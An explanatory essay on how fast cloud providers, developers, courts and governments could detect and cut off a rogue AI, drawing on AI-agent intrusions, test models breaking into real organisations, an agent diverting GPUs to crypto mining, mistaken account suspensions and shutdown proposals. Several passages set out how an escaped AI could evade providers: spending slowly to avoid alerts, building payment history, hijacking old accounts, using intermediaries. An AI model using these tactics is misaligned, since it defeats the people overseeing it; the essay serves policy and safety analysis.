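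One group of thieves tested keys from GitHub with requests kept small to avoid setting off the victim's alerts. Many victims wouldn't have received an alert anyway. Of the 2,754 accounts with leaked keys whose budget settings Truffle Security could read, only 262 had a spending alert. An AI that wanted to keep a stolen account for months could similarly avoid notice by spending little and growing slowly.

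### How fast attackers moved in 2026

Amazon runs a network of decoy machines called MadPot to attract and record attacks. In December 2026, it published the record of an AI agent that broke into a decoy posing as a server that connects AI models to outside tools. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent picked out the tool that returned cloud credentials 348 milliseconds after reading the tools' descriptions. Within ten seconds it had tested the credentials and opened a second connection. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error.

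*AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an AI agent's attack on a decoy that AWS was watching. The agent set up scheduled jobs so that it could return, listed the account's storage and users, and tried to get a key for Bedrock. It tried five ways of moving test data out, changing method whenever one failed. Attackers also find new targets faster now, according to the report. In 2024, attacks on AI software took a median of 19.5 hours to reach a new decoy. In 2026 the median was 107 minutes, and the fastest took 87 seconds. Because the target was a decoy, AWS had no customer to suspend, and 林 doesn't say whether anyone cut off the machine that the agent was attacking from.

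Real intrusions have moved at similar speeds. On 28 November 2025, an intruder with AI assistance went from stolen credentials to full control of an AWS account in eight minutes, according to TechNadu's *AI-Assisted Cloud Intrusion Compromises AWS Environment in 8 Minutes*. The intruder had found the credentials in public storage areas. Sysdig, the security company that investigated, notes that these storage areas had names typical of AI tools, and that the intruder had searched for such names. By September 2026, the security company CrowdStrike had tracked 26 AI-agent attackers in 30 days and said they completed whole intrusions in minutes, according to *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026).

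In two other cases in 2026, intruders carried out some steps very quickly but stayed much longer. Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* uses AWS's activity logs to reconstruct an intrusion carried out with a tool called CyberStrikeAI. The calls in the title averaged roughly one every 2.5 milliseconds, far too fast for a human defender to interrupt. But the whole intrusion lasted 16 days and spanned eight identities and four accounts. It is unclear what, if anything, AWS did during that time.

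The attack in the second case took 72 hours. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, summarises an investigation by the Israeli security company Sygnia into a lone attacker who wanted to extort an AWS customer. The attacker got an access key through weaknesses in one of the customer's public applications. With AI's help, the attacker then simultaneously searched for more credentials, created ways to get back in, copied databases, and damaged services to prove that the threat was real. Sygnia estimates that the attack would have taken weeks without AI. Muncaster doesn't say how AWS responded.

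The attacker in Sygnia's case created new users and keys, so restricting the original key after the first hour might have done little. The same is true of the intruder who took over an account in eight minutes. Once an attacker controls an account, the provider has to suspend the whole account or work with its owner to find every new key and user.

### Are the providers fast enough?

AWS can probably stop a takeover in time when a single key leaks on a site it watches. A restriction after 67 seconds would come well before the end of an eight-minute takeover, if the intruder couldn't assume another role. But AWS can only act that fast if it sees the key in public. The key in Sygnia's case came from inside a customer's application, so AWS may have had nothing public to find.

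A 24-hour warning is too slow to stop an attack that takes eight minutes. It could still have shortened the 16-day intrusion by about two weeks if AWS had known about the intrusion on the first day. For long intrusions like that one, the delay before somebody notices matters much more than the length of the warning.

A rogue AI might take over an account in minutes, but it would probably need to keep running for as long as it had goals to pursue. A slow provider would therefore have more chances to stop each copy than to stop a thief who takes data and leaves. Google Cloud warns that attackers can deploy another program less than an hour after breaking in, and a rogue AI could use that time to set up another copy. The five stages would start again for each new copy hosted by a different company.

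The table gives the best available time for each route. None of them measures the complete suspension of an AI agent's account.

| Route | Trigger | Typical time | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine of a leaked AWS key | The key appears on GitHub | 67 seconds after the leak | One test, from 2023; precise timestamps |
| A customer's own automatic cut-off | An exposure alert from AWS | Seconds after AWS detects the leak | The Ministry of Justice's description of its own system |
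| Mining detection | Known mining code in memory, or unusual use of machines | Google's scanner checks every 30 minutes; time to a cut-off unknown | Providers' own accounts |
| Google's notice and cure | Google becomes aware of a violation | 24 hours or more after the warning | Contract terms; no measured times |
| Outside reports of phishing | A complaint to the host | Median site lifetime of about 20 hours, mean of about 62 | Systematic measurement, but from 2007 |
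| Outside reports of malware | A complaint to the host | More than 8 days on average | Large sample, but from 2018 and early 2019 |
| Bans from a hosted model | The AI company detects misuse | Within 10 days for a whole campaign | Anthropic's account of one case in 2025 |
| Revoking stolen access to AI models | Probably the victim noticing | Unknown; one victim lost nearly $1 million in under 8 hours | Google's investigations in 2026; costs measured, response times not |

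## How often are suspensions wrong, and when do providers hold back?

Outsiders can't tell how often cloud suspensions are wrong, because no large provider seems to publish an error rate. Publicly known mistakes show that an automated suspension can hit one of a provider's bigger customers, and that repairing the damage can take far longer than lifting the suspension. Providers have mostly responded by protecting established, paying customers from automatic action, which would also protect a rogue AI that had paid its bills for a few months.

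### The Railway outage

Railway, a platform where other people host their programs, has more than three million users (TechRadar, *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'*, 2026) and spends about $2 million a month on Google Cloud (The Stack, *Google Cloud goes rogue again*). On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway's production account in an automated action that affected many accounts at once. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report*, Railway's own report on the outage, that Google did not contact individual customers beforehand.

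Railway filed an urgent support ticket at 22:22 UTC and contacted its account manager at Google. It regained access to the account at 22:29, nine minutes after the reported start of the suspension, but the outage lasted until 06:14 the next morning. The suspension had stopped Railway's virtual machines and made their disks inaccessible, and lifting it did not restore them. The first disk returned at 23:09 and the last at 23:54. The network stayed down until about 01:30, and Railway then restarted its services in stages so the backlog wouldn't overwhelm them.

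The outage also spread to machines that Google doesn't own. Railway ran some of its users' programs on AWS and on its own hardware, but it kept the list of where each program was running on Google Cloud. The machines that route visitors' requests held temporary copies of that list. When the copies began to expire at 22:35, visitors to programs on AWS and Railway's hardware got "not found" errors, even though the programs were still running. Users also couldn't retrieve their database backups, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*.

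Khanduri and De Arkland put the suspension at 22:20, but in their timeline Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 and staff identified the suspension as the cause at 22:19. If Google acted by 22:10, Railway was locked out for at least 19 minutes instead of nine, though recovery took most of the night either way.

InfoQ reported that Google had given no public explanation, but TechRadar learned that Google had seen a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. That conflicts with Railway's version of events, unless the warnings went to other customers or nobody at Railway noticed them. Some of Railway's three million users could easily have been mining, so its account may have looked suspicious for a real reason, but neither company has said so. It is also unclear how many of the other suspended accounts were mining.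 If most of them were, the suspensions could have been accurate overall even though they took down a customer worth $24 million a year.

The case weakens the argument that providers can act on weak evidence because suspension is reversible. Google reversed its decision in minutes, but Railway needed about eight hours to recover. Part of that delay came from Railway's own design, for which the company took full responsibility. Railway now plans to use Google Cloud only as a backup.

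### Earlier cases, including a real attack

In August 2016, Google warned CareSet, a healthcare research company in Houston, that one of its systems appeared to be attacking outsiders. CareSet had three days to fix the problem or explain the traffic. Its chief executive, Fred Trotter, wrote that his team probably lost a day working out which project Google meant, because the email gave only an ID number. The team then couldn't find the appeal button mentioned in the instructions. Google shut down the whole project, and CareSet lost access to its stored data as well as its machines.

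Trotter, of CareSet, blamed a false positive in an angry blog post, and Google restored access within four hours of his tweeting the post. *Here's Why Google Shut Down One of Its Cloud Customers* (Darrow, 2016) quotes him as saying he then had to "eat a little crow", because the attacks were real and a configuration error by CareSet had let outsiders misuse its systems. Customers who sincerely report a false positive can be wrong, so public complaints are a poor way to count a provider's mistakes.

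Google changed its rules after a case in June 2018, when it shut down a system that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and dozens of solar plants in eight countries. According to eWeek, the customer got no warning. Google asked for a picture of the payment card and the cardholder's identity document, and said it might delete the project if it didn't receive them within three days. The cardholder was the company's chief financial officer, who happened to be available, and service returned in about 20 minutes.

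Google apologised and announced new safeguards, which The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018) describes:

- Established customers who follow the rules and pay by invoice would no longer face automatic suspension for suspected fraud.
- Customers who pay online would get a notice and five days to fix the problem.
- For other customers, a second person would review the case before Google suspended the account.

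Google also admitted that the three-day deletion threat was an error and should have said 30 days. The safeguards didn't protect Railway in May 2026. They were about fraud, so they may not have covered that action, which was apparently aimed mostly at mining. Google may also have changed them by then.

DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, explained its own mistake in *An update on last week's customer shutdown incident* (2019). The company said a customer called Raisup started ten virtual machines that ran their processors at almost full load. Software that looks for cryptocurrency mining locked the account 101 minutes later. Raisup had been running on free credit, so it had no payment history to count in its favour.

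A DigitalOcean employee unlocked Raisup's account after 12 hours but forgot to mark its heavy processor use as approved. Three hours later, the same software locked it again. A second employee reviewed the case, missed the mistake, and turned the lockout into a permanent ban. DigitalOcean reversed the ban within four hours, after the customer complained on Twitter. Raisup had been locked out for about 46 of the previous 49 hours.

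### Suspensions that didn't stop everything

Two cases from 2025 suggest that suspensions can also fail to cut off everything they target. Google suspended the cloud account of SSLMate, a company that manages website security certificates, once in 2024 and on two consecutive Fridays in autumn 2025. *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (Ayer, 2025) says that Google never explained why. It also mentions a "lucky" customer whose connection to SSLMate worked throughout every suspension, even though its login was in the same suspended project as all the others. A rogue AI with that login could have kept using it.

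The other case concerns what happens to running programs when AWS suspends a whole account. AWS suspended Abdelkader Boudih, a software engineer, in July 2025 after he failed an identity check. Its support staff told him that his resources were gone. An AWS employee who had read his blog then took the case to senior managers, and AWS restored the account in August. AWS denied any system error in a statement to Windows Central (*AWS Data Crisis*, 2025).

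In *AWS Restored My Account*, Boudih, who blogs as Seuros, reports that AWS had stopped his virtual machines without deleting them. His database made a backup on 19 July, four days after AWS said it had terminated everything, so the suspension seems to have left at least one program running for days. This is one customer's report, but a provider that suspended a rogue AI would want to check that every service had stopped.

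### What "extremely rare" could mean

Google Cloud says false positives are "extremely rare", which could mean either that few customers are wrongly suspended or that few suspensions are wrong. Suppose a provider has a million customers, suspends 10,000 of them in a year, and is wrong about 500. Only one customer in 2,000 is wrongly suspended, which is arguably very rare, but 5% of the suspensions are mistakes. The share of suspensions that are mistakes matters more when a provider decides whether to trust its software, and it could be much higher for suspected rogue AIs because real ones would be so uncommon among customers.

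The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to publish annual indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. But a single figure for all moderation wouldn't show how often a host wrongly stopped a machine.

Public complaints can't show how often suspensions are wrong, because they include customers like Trotter, whose systems really were attacking people, and omit customers who gave up quietly. In *Project repeatedly suspended* (Harrison, 2019), a hobbyist reports that Google suspended his long-running calculations four times on suspicion of mining and reinstated him each time about two days after he appealed. Paul Nash, a Google product manager, replied that the people posting there were a tiny sample of all customers. That is fair, though four suspensions of the same harmless project suggest that the appeals did little to improve Google's software.

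A mistake in November 2026 is more relevant to recognising an AI. Google disabled the account of Noah Dunnagan, a software engineer, with a notice suggesting that a bot might have created it, according to El Khyat (2026), in *Google mistook a developer for a bot and locked him out*. Google called the suspension a mistake by its anti-hijacking systems, as Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral*. Dunnagan happens to work at Railway, but this was a personal Google account rather than a cloud project. The case is still relevant because a check for accounts opened by software is one of the few that might catch a rogue AI as it signs up.

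### Appeals can take weeks

Google Cloud promises to answer most appeals within two business days, but its own community manager has described much longer waits. Khaled_m (2025) wrote in *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project* that he had heard nothing for more than eight days after Google suspended his project over intrusion attempts. The manager, ErikaB, replied that complex cases sometimes took two to four weeks and that such a delay was "not unusual". In *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*, ErikaB (May 2026) put the wait at up to three weeks and warned that sending a second appeal could move a customer to the back of the queue. She also noted a rise in posts about suspensions, often for suspected hijacking or misuse of keys.

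Some customers have waited longer. *Paid project suspended ~3.5 weeks, appeal unanswered* (2026) is a complaint from a customer who was using Google's AI models for personal research and suspected that a short burst of image tests had triggered the suspension. These complaints come from people who were unhappy enough to post, so the typical wait may be much shorter.

Publicity often gets an account restored faster than the appeals process does. Trotter, Raisup, SSLMate and Dunnagan all got their accounts back soon after their complaints spread online, and a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised to help Dunnagan. Most customers can't count on that kind of attention. Publicity is also a weak test of honesty, because a rogue AI posing as a small business could write a sympathetic post as well as a real owner could.

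Providers have some reason to review appeals slowly. DigitalOcean says that most of the appeals it receives come from real abusers, so an employee who approved them quickly would let many abusers back in. Faster appeals would make mistaken suspensions much less harmful, but only if reviewers could tell wrongly suspended customers from abusers.

### The owner of a hijacked account loses twice

Suspending a hijacked account stops both the intruder and the honest customer. fernandoredondo (2026) describes the effect on a customer in *Suspended Google Cloud Project*. Google suspended his project in April 2026 because it suspected someone had hijacked it. About 1,200 paying users, many of them students preparing for exams, could no longer log in. He had removed the exposed keys from his code, but he couldn't revoke them because the suspension had locked him out of the control panel. Nine days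 after appealing, he was still waiting.

The lockout can also hide evidence from the account's owner. Ikard's *What if Gmail went down for 7+ days* describes an online shop that lost its internal operations system after an intruder used its project to run Google's AI models. The owners couldn't read the activity logs, which might have shown how the intruder got in. If a rogue AI had hijacked the account, the logs might also show where else it had gone. Google could read them, but the owners would know much better which activity was normal.

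AWS's quarantine of leaked keys has the opposite weakness, because the keys stay active and an intruder may still have a way in. A provider may accept that risk to avoid harming the owner, since shutting everything down may put the owner out of business.

Trotter also pointed out that anyone who wanted to take a company offline could break into one of its servers and launch obvious attacks from it, and the provider's software would then suspend the company. A rogue AI could do the same to a security company that was hunting it.

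### Why established customers get more patience

A provider earns little from any single suspicious account. A rogue AI renting eight GPUs at $3 an hour each would pay about $17,500 a month, a trivial sum for AWS. The provider has more to lose from wrongly cutting off a good customer. Google may lose most of the $24 million a year it gets from Railway, and InfoQ quotes a Railway customer who moved to Microsoft's cloud the day after the outage. Sharma reports that after the Dunnagan case, many developers said they would keep Google's AI tools away from their main accounts.

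Lawsuits are probably a smaller worry, given the standard limits on damages and Parler's failure to get an injunction. But a large customer can afford to sue even if it is likely to lose.

Providers therefore treat an account's age and good payment record as signs of honesty. After the Raisup mistake, DigitalOcean considered having a person review flagged accounts more than 90 days old instead of letting its software power them down automatically. Nash explained in the Harrison thread that most violations come from new accounts, often ones opened for fraud, and that Google holds itself to a higher standard before suspending large, long-standing customers.

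This makes sense against card thieves, who rarely pay for long, but it would work badly against a patient AI. An AI that rented a small machine, paid for three months and then expanded would already qualify for human review by the time it did anything suspicious. Hijacking an old account would get it the same protection faster. The Railway case shows that the protection isn't complete, but automatic action broad enough to affect Railway also causes the kind of mistake that makes providers add more exemptions.

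### Hosts that sell tolerance

Some hosts, which security researchers call bulletproof hosts, make money by ignoring complaints. Their customers pay extra to stay online after abuse reports arrive. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian host that they accused of serving the LockBit ransomware gang. Even perfect logs from a victim may not persuade such a company to act, because better evidence doesn't change its incentives. The host may even forward the complaint so that its customer can move to a new address.

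Criminals also rent from reputable clouds through intermediaries. In May 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull, a Philippines-based company that it accused of buying IP addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and selling them to operators of scam websites. The intermediary is the cloud company's paying customer, so the scammer never has to open an account there. If the cloud company suspends one address, the intermediary can give the scammer another.

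A rogue AI could use the same arrangement. Unlike a bulletproof host, though, the underlying large cloud provider has a reputation to protect and can suspend the intermediary's whole account. But it can be hard for the provider to tell whether the intermediary is a criminal front or an honest platform with a few bad users, and wrongly suspending an honest platform can cause an outage like Railway's.

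### What moved Microsoft in 2025

Microsoft cut off two large customers by choice in 2025, at very different speeds. The EU announced sanctions covering the Indian refiner Nayara Energy on 18 July, and Microsoft stopped its services to the company four days later, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Microsoft acted without anyone having to complain. Nayara accused it of acting on its own interpretation of the sanctions and turned to Rediff, an Indian company, for replacements. Microsoft restored service eight days after the cut-off, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025).

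The other case took much longer. On 6 August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) noted that its standard terms forbid this use. Nine days after the article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a formal review, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft's president told staff that the company had disabled a set of services to the unit (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

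The delay was partly due to a lack of evidence. Smith said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get because of its privacy commitments to customers, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. Microsoft was also under pressure from employees, who had been protesting the military's use of its technology. The digital-rights group EFF asked Google and Amazon similar questions and says neither gave a substantive answer.

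Neither customer was attacking other computers, so these cases are a useful guide to how a provider might treat a quiet AI. Microsoft acted within days when it had a clear legal reason, even against a company that could sue. It took seven weeks to act on a public accusation, although the accusation came from a major newspaper with inside sources. Microsoft also disabled only some of the unit's services, and a rogue AI treated the same way might carry on with the rest.

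### Would AWS drop a paying customer that was an escaped AI?

People who write about AI risk disagree about whether providers would suspend a rogue AI's account. Sceptics argue that AWS has a strong reason to act when a customer uses a lot of computing and won't pay, but much less reason to act on a caller's claim that a paying customer is a rogue AI. A human accomplice may have opened the account. Some legal scholars also argue that a US limited liability company could operate without any human members, which would let an AI use the company as the legal customer.

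The other side thinks shutting down an AI on AWS would be easy once it had been identified. AWS could drop the customer at will, and hosting an autonomous AI that might be planning something terrible would be awful publicity. Other companies could add pressure, much as payment processors have pushed websites and app stores to remove sexual content. If AWS still hesitated, the government could treat the AI as a threat to national security.

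The optimists are right that AWS's contract lets it end service to anyone, though in the hardest cases only with 30 days' notice. But as the sceptics suggest, a busy abuse department probably wouldn't act on a stranger's claim without logs. AWS can't read the machine's memory to check the claim, and it presumably also gets reports from cranks and from people who want a competitor taken offline.

AWS would respond very differently to a call from the model's developer, because the call would point to a breach of contract and might come from a large business partner. It would probably act within hours or a few days. Publicity would probably work too, but it could take 50 days, which is a long time to leave a rogue AI running.

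So the outcome depends more on who reports this AI and what they can prove than on whether AWS cares about escaped AIs. There would be no such accuser for an AI that escaped from a laboratory unnoticed, or for one that an ordinary user set up and lost control of.

### Making mistakes cheaper

Providers could act on weaker evidence if their first step did less damage. The options differ in what they stop a rogue AI from doing and what they still let an honest customer do.

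| Measure | What a rogue AI loses | What an honest customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Block new machines | The ability to grow in that account | Everything already running |
| Cut the quota for a hosted model to zero | Its reasoning, if it depends on that model | All other services |
| Slow suspicious traffic | Speed | Most normal service |
| Isolate one machine from the network | All contact with the outside from that machine | The other machines, and the isolated one's memory and files |
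| Stop one machine | That copy, until someone restarts it | The other machines and the stored files |
| Suspend the project | Everything in the project | Stored data, after a successful appeal |

Providers already use several restrictions short of full suspension. When a Google reseller suspends a customer's billing subaccount, the customer can't create new machines but can still use and change existing ones. *Gemini API project-wide quota set to 0 RPM after policy notice* describes a user who lost access to Google's AI models across a whole project despite a positive balance.

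Isolation looks like the best first step against a suspected AI. The provider blocks the machine's network traffic but leaves the machine on. An agent that relies on a hosted model can no longer reach that model. An agent with its own weights on the machine can keep running, but it can't attack anyone or copy itself to another company's machines. If the suspicion was wrong, the provider only has to unblock the traffic, which avoids a slow restart like Railway's.

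Isolating one machine instead of suspending a whole account could lower the bar of proof, as some invented figures show. Suppose suspending a real rogue AI's account would prevent $10 million of harm, and suspending an honest customer by mistake would cost $1 million. Suspension is worthwhile on average if the suspicion has more than a 1/(1 + 10) chance of being right, or about 9%. Now suppose isolating one machine prevents only half the harm, because the AI has others, but a mistake costs $10,000. The threshold falls to about 0.2%. A detector whose flags are right 1% of the time would therefore justify automatic isolation but fall far short of justifying automatic suspension.

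The provider doesn't bear all of these costs, so its threshold may differ. Isolation is also less effective if the AI has copies in several accounts, because the isolated copy's silence would warn the others.

Restricted access during a suspension would also help honest owners. Ikard wants Google to let the owner of a hijacked project change keys, read logs and turn off services while the rest stays locked. The provider would first have to confirm, perhaps by phone or in person, that it was giving this access to the owner and not the intruder.

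Google's practice has been uneven. *WORD OF CAUTION* (2026) is an account by a customer who connected OpenClaw, an AI agent program, to Google's Gemini models for about two hours and admits that this broke the rules. Within 12 hours, Google froze the customer's entire account, including unrelated projects and every backup, without first slowing or blocking the agent's access to the models. The account was still frozen six days later. According to Sharma, Google said in November 2026 that its standard approach to people who misuse Gemini is to warn them first and then disable only that service, which would have spared this customer's other projects.

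## Are providers faster than developers, courts and governments?

Cloud providers can usually act faster than courts or governments, because they don't need anyone's permission to switch off their own machines. An AI developer can be faster still when it runs the model itself, but only if someone is monitoring it. When Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic took months to notice some of the break-ins, and its July report doesn't mention any cloud provider noticing sooner.

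### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching its own records of 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents from those runs in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation.

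Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An unreleased Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

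These models were attempting the tasks Anthropic had set them, so none was rogue in the sense of pursuing its own goals. None copied itself anywhere. Anthropic could have stopped any of them by ending the test, which should have made these easy cases for a developer.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and identified all three incidents by Friday. It notified the affected organisations on Monday, though it had trouble reaching one of them. Neither of the other two had detected the break-in.

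In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed it in its first search and found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and Anthropic found no other case as serious.

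Anthropic found three incidents in two days once it looked, but it took about seven months to find the fourth. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Someone watching live would have had hours to intervene, which is plenty of time for a developer that can stop the model with one command.

PyPI was the only outside company known to have stopped any part of these attacks. Its security systems automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, apparently without detecting that an AI had published it. This supports the case for acting on harmful behaviour without first identifying who is behind it. But by then the package had run on a security company's scanner and sent out credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database.

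Sign-up checks had also slowed Mythos 5. It needed an email address to register with PyPI and a phone number to get the email address, and it failed to find money for one. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked.

The research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases.

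Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, and the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it wrongly classed the surroundings as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. A provider watching network traffic couldn't be misled that way, because connection requests to 9,000 strangers' systems look like a scan regardless of the model's reasoning.

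Other organisations had similar incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model's internet access was intentional. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report cases that Meta and Google confirmed.

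### A cloud firewall that noticed first

In one earlier case, the alert came from a provider's firewall. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained an AI agent, ROME, on Alibaba's own cloud. *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical report on the model, describes an urgent early-morning meeting after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

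The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. The violations recurred across several training runs, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs. The suspicious traffic occurred while the agent was running code. Nobody had told it to mine, but it had diverted some of the GPUs to mining and opened a connection to an outside machine.

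The firewall detected a problem but couldn't identify an AI as the cause. Only the researchers had the logs needed to do that. They don't report that Alibaba Cloud suspended their account, and it isn't clear how long the diagnosis took. The repeated violations suggest that the first alert didn't stop the behaviour. Cooperation was probably easier than usual because the provider and the customer belonged to the same corporate group.

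| Case | Who noticed first | Delay | What ended it | Action by an outside provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | About seven months | Unclear | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Up to almost four months | No outside intervention reported | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI noticed the package; Anthropic noticed the break-in | About an hour for the package; up to almost four months for the break-in | No outside intervention reported, apart from the package's removal | PyPI removed the package |
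| Anthropic's research model | Anthropic | Up to almost four months | The model stopped itself | None reported |
| ROME | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Unclear | The researchers traced the traffic to the agent | An alert, but no reported suspension |

These cases are weak evidence about how providers would treat an escaped AI, because no provider had to decide whether to cut off a customer it didn't know. They do show that an AI can break into systems without its developer or its victims noticing for months.

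### What each responder can see and stop

A developer has the best evidence about its own model. It can read the model's reasoning, compare the model's behaviour with earlier tests, and recognise the weights. It can also stop every copy it runs. If a copy escapes to a rented machine, the developer still knows the model but cannot stop that copy itself, so it has to ask the company that controls the machine for help.

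A developer's first diagnosis can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. A developer that mistook an escape for a configuration error might not call a provider until the AI had moved elsewhere.

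Victims may have the clearest evidence of harm, but only if they check their logs. They can protect themselves by blocking the attacker's address and changing their passwords, but the AI can still attack others. To stop it at the source, they have to complain to the provider.

Providers can stop any copy on their own machines, and an ordinary response to abuse takes from about a minute to several days. They are well placed to notice a noisy attack but poorly placed to recognise an AI.

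Courts are slower, but their orders can cover many companies at once. In October 2020, a US federal court let Microsoft act against Trickbot, a network of hacked computers that criminals used to spread malware. Microsoft announced the order on 12 October. By 18 October, it and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified, according to *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (Burt, 2020). The 128 included 59 servers that the criminals tried to add after the operation began.

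One hosting provider acted less than six minutes after Microsoft notified it. Microsoft spent most of the six days finding servers and reaching the companies that hosted them, and those six days don't include the investigation before it went to court. A rogue AI that kept renting new machines would cause the same problem as Trickbot's operators, possibly much faster.

Governments can combine evidence from all the other responders with their own intelligence. But officials must first agree on what is happening and what the law lets them do about it.

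| Responder | Its best evidence | What it can stop | A documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's reasoning and test records | Copies it runs or serves itself | Stopped its tests the day it looked, up to almost four months after the earliest of three break-ins |
| Victim | Logs of the attack | Access to its own systems | Two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing until Anthropic told them |
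| Provider | Traffic, bills and abuse reports | Anything on its own machines | 67 seconds to restrict a leaked key; often hours or days after a complaint |
| Court | Whatever the parties file | Services of companies it can bind | Six days to disable most of Trickbot's servers |
| Government | Intelligence, plus reports from the others | Whatever the law allows within its territory | No known shutdown of a rogue AI |

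The quickest way to stop a copy of a model running on rented machines would probably be for the developer to call the provider. The developer can recognize the copy, the provider can shut it down, and neither has to persuade a court or government first.

That call could still come late. Anthropic identified its three incidents by a Friday and notified the victims the following Monday. The tests were over, so the delay probably did little harm. If a live copy of a model had been running on a rented machine, it would have had about 60 hours to set up more copies. The developer would also have had to find someone at the provider who was at work, understood the problem, and had authority to act.

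### Plans for losing control of an AI

Researchers have started writing emergency plans for this kind of event. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani and colleagues, 2025) divides the response into detection, escalation (passing the warning to people who can act on it), and containment.

Providers have a part in detection, escalation and containment. They can detect a scan or an unusual burst of GPU use, may need to warn a developer or a government, and can contain the AI by isolating or stopping the machines it runs on. Escalation currently looks like the weakest of the three stages. Abuse reports have a standard form and an inbox, but the form isn't well suited to a developer reporting that it thinks its model is running on the provider's servers.

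*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades incidents by severity and duration. From lowest to highest, the grades are "deviation", "bounded loss of control" and "strict loss of control". A provider could use grades like these to choose a response, such as isolating one machine for a minor deviation, or suspending every linked account if the AI was causing severe harm and nobody could regain control of it.

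Stix and colleagues put more weight on limiting what an AI can do before anything goes wrong. They recommend controlling where companies deploy it, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Anthropic's four test incidents fit this advice well, because cutting off internet access as planned would have prevented all of them. Stix and colleagues also include emergency response, testing and monitoring in their plan for the period when AI systems could cause a serious loss of control.

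Reports like these can recommend an emergency contact list, but they can't make companies keep one or answer calls. A workable list would name the person at each developer who can confirm an escape and the person at each provider who can stop a machine at any hour. It would also have to include small GPU rental companies, since an escaped AI would have no reason to avoid providers that weren't involved in the planning.

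### Britain's proposed shutdown power

A proposal in the UK Parliament would go further by making emergency contacts and rehearsals a legal duty. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on protecting essential computer systems. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, worked with him on it, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Sobel argued that a superintelligent AI outside human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike.

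Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, and one independent. According to UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), it would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State, a senior minister, "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system it uses or deploys.

The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

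- Something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer system.
- An AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

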